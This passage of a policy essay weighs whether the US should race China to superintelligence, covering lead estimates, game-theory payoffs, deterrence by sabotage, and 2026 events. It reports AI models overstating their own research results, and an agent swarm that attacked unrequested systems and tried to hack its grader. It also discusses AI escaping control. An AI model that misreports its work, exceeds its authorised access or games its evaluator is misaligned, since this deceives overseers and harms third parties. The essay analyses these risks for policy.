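A lead of a few months could still be decisive if an intelligence explosion sped up research enough. Aschenbrenner's comparison is the Gulf War, in which the coalition had a technological lead of 20 to 30 years over Iraq. For a three-month lead to be worth that much, military research would have to run roughly 80 to 120 times faster than normal. With a seven-month lead, it would have to run about 35 to 50 times faster. Aschenbrenner's main forecast, a century of invention in less than a decade, implies a speed-up of a little over ten, which would make three months worth about two and a half years. That would be a serious advantage over a nuclear power, but much smaller than the coalition's over Iraq.

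The companies say AI is already speeding up their work. Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that developers were increasingly using AI to train new models, and that "a period of great acceleration" had begun. Its most concrete example comes from cybersecurity, a related field. With help from Mythos Preview, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025.

Epoch AI tested a harder skill, coming up with a new research idea. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), it asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 2 per cent. Each model's write-up overstated its result. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task. They already knew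 of the human method, so their scores are weaker evidence of whether they can invent one.

Epoch got a similar result when it gave six models 11 tasks from its own work. As Mantell and Stewart describe it, the best models did well at coding and data analysis but poorly at designing informative experiments and interpreting the results. Open-weight models struggled even with the well-defined tasks. The open-weight result suggests that Chinese labs could be further behind in automating research than their benchmark scores imply.

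The companies' reports and Epoch's tests can both be right. If coding takes up half of a research team's time and AI makes it instantaneous, the team will work only twice as fast, because people still have to do the other half at the old speed. Research would speed up much more only if AI did nearly all of the work, including the part that Epoch found hardest for AI. But Epoch tested only one invention, and the labs have already replaced the two models that failed at it. Their successors may soon succeed.

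If AI does take over most research, the gap in chips will matter more than it does now. A Chinese lab that copied an American automated researcher would have one just as good, but an American lab could run many more copies of it. American labs could also stop selling access to their best models, so nobody could distil them. I think this is the best reason to believe the American position is stronger than a lead of a few months suggests.

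### Whether the winner could dominate

The philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that the winner of the race could overpower the loser. They picture AI progress as a series of numbered levels. The case for racing seems to assume that at some level, a country can defeat anyone who is one level behind. They think it at least as plausible that a country would need a big gap, such as level 30 against level 15, and they give several reasons why a gap like that would be hard to open:

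- Extra computing power and data may bring diminishing returns, which makes it cheaper to catch up than to pull ahead.
- A follower can distil the leader's models or steal them. On a five-level scale of security, where the top level can stop the best-equipped states, experts generally place AI companies at level two or three.
- A country that feared defeat could sabotage the leader's data centres or fire missiles at them.

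They add that an intelligence explosion might not help the leader, because rapid progress makes people more likely to lose control of their AI systems, and then no country would have the advantage. They consider none of these points conclusive. The chip figures seem to weaken the point about theft, because a thief needs computing power to make full use of what it steals.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use game theory to show how their doubts affect the choice to race. The numbers below represent how good each outcome is for the United States, and only their order matters.

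| Outcome | As supporters of racing see it | As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see it |
|---|---|---|
| Only the US races | 4 | 3 |
| Neither country races | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |
| Only China races | 0 | 0 |

In the first column, the US does better by racing whatever China does. This makes the race a prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries race and end up worse off than if neither had. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3 because the winner may not be able to dominate. They also lower the value of both countries racing because of the catastrophic risks, and conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

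That conclusion is weaker than it sounds. On their own numbers, the US still does better to race if China races, and now does equally well either way if China holds back. The argument could have gone further. If the winner probably can't dominate the loser, then being the only country not to race is also less terrible, and the 0 in the last row should be higher. If it were above 1, the US would do better to hold back even if China raced.

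Stefan Bauschard, a debate coach who writes about AI, points out that industry, energy and deployment also count. China is strong in all three. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite research by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe suggesting that military strength will depend mainly on large numbers of the most important weapons, such as drones. China's factories would make the country hard to dominate, even for a rival with better AI. Those factories are also why Amodei fears a China whose AI only matches America's.

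Energy has helped China less than Aschenbrenner expected. Yew and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, describe a huge expansion of China's power supply that could help it narrow the gap with the US. But Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, shows how much power poor chips waste. The campus is one of the largest AI data centres in China, with up to 286 megawatts of capacity for AI. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimate from satellite images that it has about 7 per cent of the computing power of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre.

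### What China is trying to do

Lovely found no evidence in the Commission's 2024 report that China was racing to AGI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, looked more widely in "The Most Dangerous Fiction" (2025). According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, he found that neither China's public rhetoric nor the available evidence on its investment and concentration of resources supported the idea that it was racing. He also argues that talk of a race creates mistrust, which makes it harder for the US and China to cooperate.

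Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add their own evidence: governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced AI, researchers still moved between countries, and many leading models were open-weight. Many leading Chinese models are still open-weight at the end of 2026. A government that expected superintelligence to decide the balance of power would be unlikely to let Moonshot and Z.ai publish their best models, since the US military could download them too. This doesn't rule out a secret project, but one would need many chips, and China is short of them.

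There is real evidence that China is racing to build AGI, but most of it concerns spending on AI and chips or military use of existing AI. Anthropic says Beijing has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and semiconductors. Aschenbrenner, however, expected an American superintelligence project to cost trillions, and some of China's biggest chip programmes began years before the export controls. Anthropic also reports that the Chinese military is buying commercial AI, including DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and support cyberattacks. This gives the United States good reason to worry about Chinese military AI, but it doesn't show that the Chinese government wants AGI, since American forces use commercial AI too and an army can want better drones for their own sake.

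The House report of November 2026 also leaves open whether China is in the same race. It criticizes Chinese labs for copying American models, but that concerns how the labs keep up, not what Beijing wants them to build.

Some Chinese companies do have the larger ambition. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, said in September 2025 that the company's ultimate goal was artificial superintelligence. But private money pays for much of this work. Z.ai listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation put its market value at $65 billion by July, on revenue of $105 million the year before. That valuation reflects investors' high expectations rather than a state programme, although Beijing could try to turn these companies into one.

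Brookings describes China as running several AI races rather than one. This fits Beijing's interest in robots and its "AI+" initiative, which promotes the use of AI across the economy. It also fits Luong's account of what Chinese officials mean by "AGI". If this is right, the two countries do compete, but the US could win the race to superintelligence and still lose in manufacturing or robotics.

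Beijing now appears to take superintelligence more seriously. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

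Supporters of racing could see the essay as evidence that the Party has recognised what the technology could do, as Aschenbrenner predicted. But the essay describes an intelligence explosion as a danger, and a government that believed this would have its own reason to want limits. A single essay is not government policy, and the fear of losing control has not stopped American companies from building more powerful systems. Still, anyone who claims that Beijing is determined to build superintelligence now has to explain why the Party's own journal published a warning against it.

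## Does racing make both countries less safe?

Even if Beijing is not racing to superintelligence now, an American race could give it a reason to start. Critics of racing think this would happen through a security dilemma. The United States speeds up its AI development and restricts China's supply of chips, which Washington sees as self-protection. Chinese planners can't see that intention, and they hear American authors promise a decisive advantage and the head of an American AI company hope for an "eternal 1991". China then builds faster, spies on American labs or prepares to sabotage them, and Washington takes this as proof that it was right to hurry. Both governments become reluctant to spend time on safety because they think the delay would help the other.

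Not all of this has happened. Before its crackdown in November 2026, Washington had repeatedly loosened its chip controls, for example by letting Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China under certain conditions. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, take this as a sign that the US government has not consistently tried to race either. But the idea of a race can reduce safety even if China never responds, by weakening American rules. The Trump administration already cites the danger of falling behind when it argues against regulating AI.

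Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain why speed itself reduces safety. If racing makes AI development twice as fast, each generation of models is the newest for half as long, so researchers have half the time to study it before something more dangerous replaces it. Supporters of racing reply that slower development would delay safety work too, because safety researchers need powerful models to study and will soon need them as assistants. That is true, but researchers would still get the same models and have longer to work on each. Much safety research also consists of testing models for danger, and a bad result is of little use to a lab that feels it can't stop.

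### The Manhattan Trap

The most systematic version of the critics' case is *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), which accepts the premises of those who favor a race. It assumes that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational, put survival first and understand what is at stake. Katzke and Futerman argue that these same assumptions make a race extremely dangerous.

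The first danger is war. Aschenbrenner concedes that whoever is second will be tempted to strike before it is too late. Katzke and Futerman think China might use cyberattacks or conventional missiles, gambling that the United States would not answer with an all-out nuclear strike. They cite a war game about a race to advanced AI, in which the countries that fell behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict. The game is weak evidence, because its players risk much less than heads of state do.

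Better security at the American labs would not remove the danger. If China can steal the results, it keeps pace and the US gains little by racing, but if it can't, it has more reason to attack. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways out of this dilemma: China has not grasped what superintelligence means, the US can hide how close it is, or China thinks it may win. They reject the first because an unaware China would give the US no reason to race. But China could be unaware today and aware in three years, in which case Aschenbrenner's plan for the US to get far ahead before then makes sense. The risk of an attack would then come later, when the US was closer to winning.

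The second danger is losing control of the AI. A country could pull decisively ahead only if its AI improved very fast, since otherwise others would catch up or intervene. But control is hardest when AI improves fast, because methods that work on one generation may fail on the next. A system able to defeat the world's armies could also defeat the army of the country that built it.

The third danger is that whoever commanded such a system would have the same advantage over Congress, the courts and the rest of their own country. Soldiers can refuse an illegal order, but a superintelligence would refuse only if its makers had designed it to. Aschenbrenner shares this fear, but Katzke and Futerman doubt that a hurried, secret project would allow much of the oversight he wants.

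These arguments apply only to a race for decisive advantage. Katzke and Futerman explicitly distinguish such a race from keeping a general technological lead over China. Much of what Anthropic asks for in its 2028 paper could count as the latter, but Amodei's entente does not, because it aims at military superiority.

Rendall and colleagues group the dangers slightly differently: the US could lose the race, start a war or lose control of AI. They are less sure than Katzke and Futerman that a government would attack to stop a rival's AI project. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and a nuclear power seems unlikely to go to war over harmless-looking data centres. But the US did risk nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. They also describe how a war could start less deliberately. Neither side can count AI capability as it can count missiles, so both might enter a crisis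 over Taiwan expecting to win.

The leaders' disbelief may therefore make war less likely, but it also makes them less likely to take precautions against losing control.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

"Superintelligence Strategy" (2025), by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argues that the threat of attack could keep the peace. Any superpower would threaten to sabotage a rival's AI project rather than let the rival turn its lead into permanent dominance. The paper calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence, and Hendrycks and Khoja defend the idea against critics in "AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option" (2025). On this view, a crash programme like the one the Commission proposed would invite attacks that could wreck it.

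Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum agree that deterrence might buy time but doubt it would last. Bombing or hacking a data centre doesn't stop researchers from finding better algorithms, and a developer would no longer need a giant data centre if those algorithms were good enough. Tighter security could make covert sabotage and cyberattacks impossible, leaving missiles as the only threat. Deterrence also works only if both governments believe in it. A leader who thought superintelligence was a fantasy would see no reason to hold back or to expect an attack.

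Deterrence would fail if the threat of sabotage were too weak to stop a project. The threat could still lead to war, especially if one government wrongly believed that the other was about to finish its project.

### A worked example

Much of the dispute is about what each government should do when it isn't sure what the other will do. The illustrative numbers in this example show how good each outcome is for the United States. China faces the same choice with the roles reversed.

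| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US restrains | 8 | 0 |
| US races | 10 | 3 |

Each country does better here by racing, whatever the other does. It gets 10 instead of 8 if the other doesn't race, and 3 instead of 0 if the other does. Both therefore race and get 3 each, although they could have had 8 each if neither had raced.

Now suppose that racing while China restrains carries a 50 per cent chance of a catastrophe worth 0. The average payoff from racing alone then falls from 10 to 5. The US now does better to restrain if China restrains, but should still race if China races. This game is called a trust dilemma, and Katzke and Futerman think it is the one the two countries are really in.

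If China shows restraint with probability *p*, restraint is worth 8*p* to the US on average, and racing is worth 5*p* + 3(1 − *p*). Restraint is therefore worth more than racing when *p* is greater than one half.

The answer depends heavily on the size of the risk. In this example, if China holds back, the US still does best by racing unless the chance of catastrophe exceeds 20 per cent. If that chance is 30 per cent, the US should hold back only if it is more than 75 per cent sure that China will too.

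In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use surveys of AI researchers to put the risk of catastrophe from racing at 15 per cent. That risk would not change the answer in this example. But the example treats a catastrophe as no worse than losing the race, and Roussel and colleagues think it could be far worse. If a catastrophe were worth −10, a 15 per cent risk would lower the payoff for racing while the other country holds back to 7, and restraint could again be the better choice.

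The critics' own numbers are more favourable to restraint. Katzke and Futerman score the outcome for each country as 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 0 if it holds back alone and 1 if both race. On those figures, holding back is the better choice if the other country is more than about 11 per cent likely to do the same. In their final table, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5 to reflect the benefits of working together, which puts the threshold at one in three. The critics chose these numbers to express their judgement of the dangers, so the numbers can't serve as evidence for that judgement.

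Supporters and critics of racing can therefore accept the same mathematics and still disagree about how likely a catastrophe is and how far each country can trust the other. Katzke and Futerman give an example of why trust matters. Suppose the US thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, but that China has a 20 per cent chance of building it if the US does not. A US government concerned only with its own survival would build it. An agreement that cut China's chances to 5 per cent would reverse that decision, even if the technology were no safer.

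### Whether either side could check

An agreement like that needs verification, and inspectors who can see enough to catch cheating may also see military secrets. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence is easier to police than AI in general, because a project would need enormous data centres, which satellites can spot, and nothing in the economy would depend on it until it succeeded. They add that verification need not be perfect if both sides greatly prefer restraint.

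Verification is the weakest part of the case for cooperation, because satellites can find a large data centre but can't show what it is being used for. Katzke and Futerman accept that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, would make verification harder. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say there are few concrete proposals for enforcement. They want outside checks, and penalties such as severe economic sanctions for countries that cheat.

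Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also suggest more modest kinds of cooperation, such as shared safety tests and joint work against misuse. They don't say what a country should do if its rival is certain to race whatever happens, because they think no rival is that fixed in its plans. Much of their argument will therefore seem irrelevant to readers who think Beijing is certain to race.

### What the American lead bought in 2026

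Aschenbrenner replies to the critics that a long lead gives the United States room to slow down for safety. Roussel and colleagues' model partly supports him. Rivals are most tempted to race when they are almost level, while a country far ahead can pause without giving up much. But the country behind may then see a chance to overtake by cutting corners on safety.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026), one of the best-known advocates of an American lead, argued that it was time to slow down. He gave two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. And in an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that graded them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12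 months such a swarm could take over much of the internet.

The plan has three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have. Anthropic committed to this at once.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

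China limits how far the second step can go. Unless China slows down too, American companies can slow down only by the length of their lead before it catches up. Most estimates put that lead at three to seven months, while Amodei hopes for "an extra year or two" to work on safety. He says the United States can pace development without losing its lead. His follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), describes the third step as working with China on safety while keeping export controls, and rejects a complete pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

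In November, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei announced that the company had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in December that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The effect is probably small because Anthropic's smaller experiments continue and its competitors have not stopped. The estimate doesn't measure how much safer the extra six weeks might make Anthropic's own model.

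Other company heads, including Altman and Elon Musk, backed the September call to slow down. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that Anthropic wanted rules that would suit itself. The plan asks for a law requiring risk assessments, outside tests and speed limits on AI that builds better AI. Such a law would make it easier for one company to slow down without losing ground to the others, but Congress has not passed one.

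A more common objection is that slowing down would help China. Roussel and colleagues quote the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, as saying that if the US stopped alone, it would "hand an enormous advantage to China". A long halt might well do that. But Anthropic's delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, which can't give China much, so the objection is a poor one against it.

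Rendall and colleagues quote Trump's position as "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" According to the Al Jazeera report *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026), he likened warnings about AI to "hoaxes" on September 26 and said the country would not be "putting on brakes". He said people who wanted brakes were trying to stop American progress "because we're leading China by a lot".

Aschenbrenner expected the US to use its lead to make room for safety, but Trump treats that lead as something to protect from safety measures. This is only a partial test of Aschenbrenner's theory, since he had in mind a two-year lead and a government that took superintelligence seriously. But it supports the complaint by Rendall and colleagues that he simply assumed Washington would care about a safety regime once it was ahead.

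### The accord and the hotline

In September, the White House nevertheless issued a voluntary Accord on Super Intelligence, which encourages AI companies to let in outside evaluators, much as Amodei proposed. The US and China also held talks on AI that month. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) contrasts these talks with Trump's public rejection of such limits.

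Xi Jinping then came to Washington for a three-day summit and urged that AI stay "under human control", according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). The two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports no major breakthroughs, but analysts thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating.

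The incident channel could help prevent the accidental war that worries Rendall and colleagues. If a Chinese AI agent broke into an American power company, Beijing could quickly explain that nobody had ordered it to. But neither side would learn from the channel what the other is building, so it does little to make restraint safer.

Trump has refused to go much further. He said on the day the agreement was announced that he "would rather not integrate" American and Chinese AI efforts, and three days later that working with Xi on governing AI would hurt American companies, according to KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*. On November 19 he rejected global regulation while Xi again called for cooperation on safety, as Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports. Xi risks little by making these appeals while China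 is behind, because a slowdown would hurt the leading country more. An offer to admit inspectors to Chinese data centres would be a better sign of what Beijing wants.

The United States could still share safety methods without a treaty. Rendall and colleagues point out that during the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because a stolen or accidental Soviet bomb would have threatened Americans too. Likewise, neither country wants the other to lose control of a superintelligence. AI safety methods may be harder to share than permissive action links, though, because a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can also make it more useful to an army.
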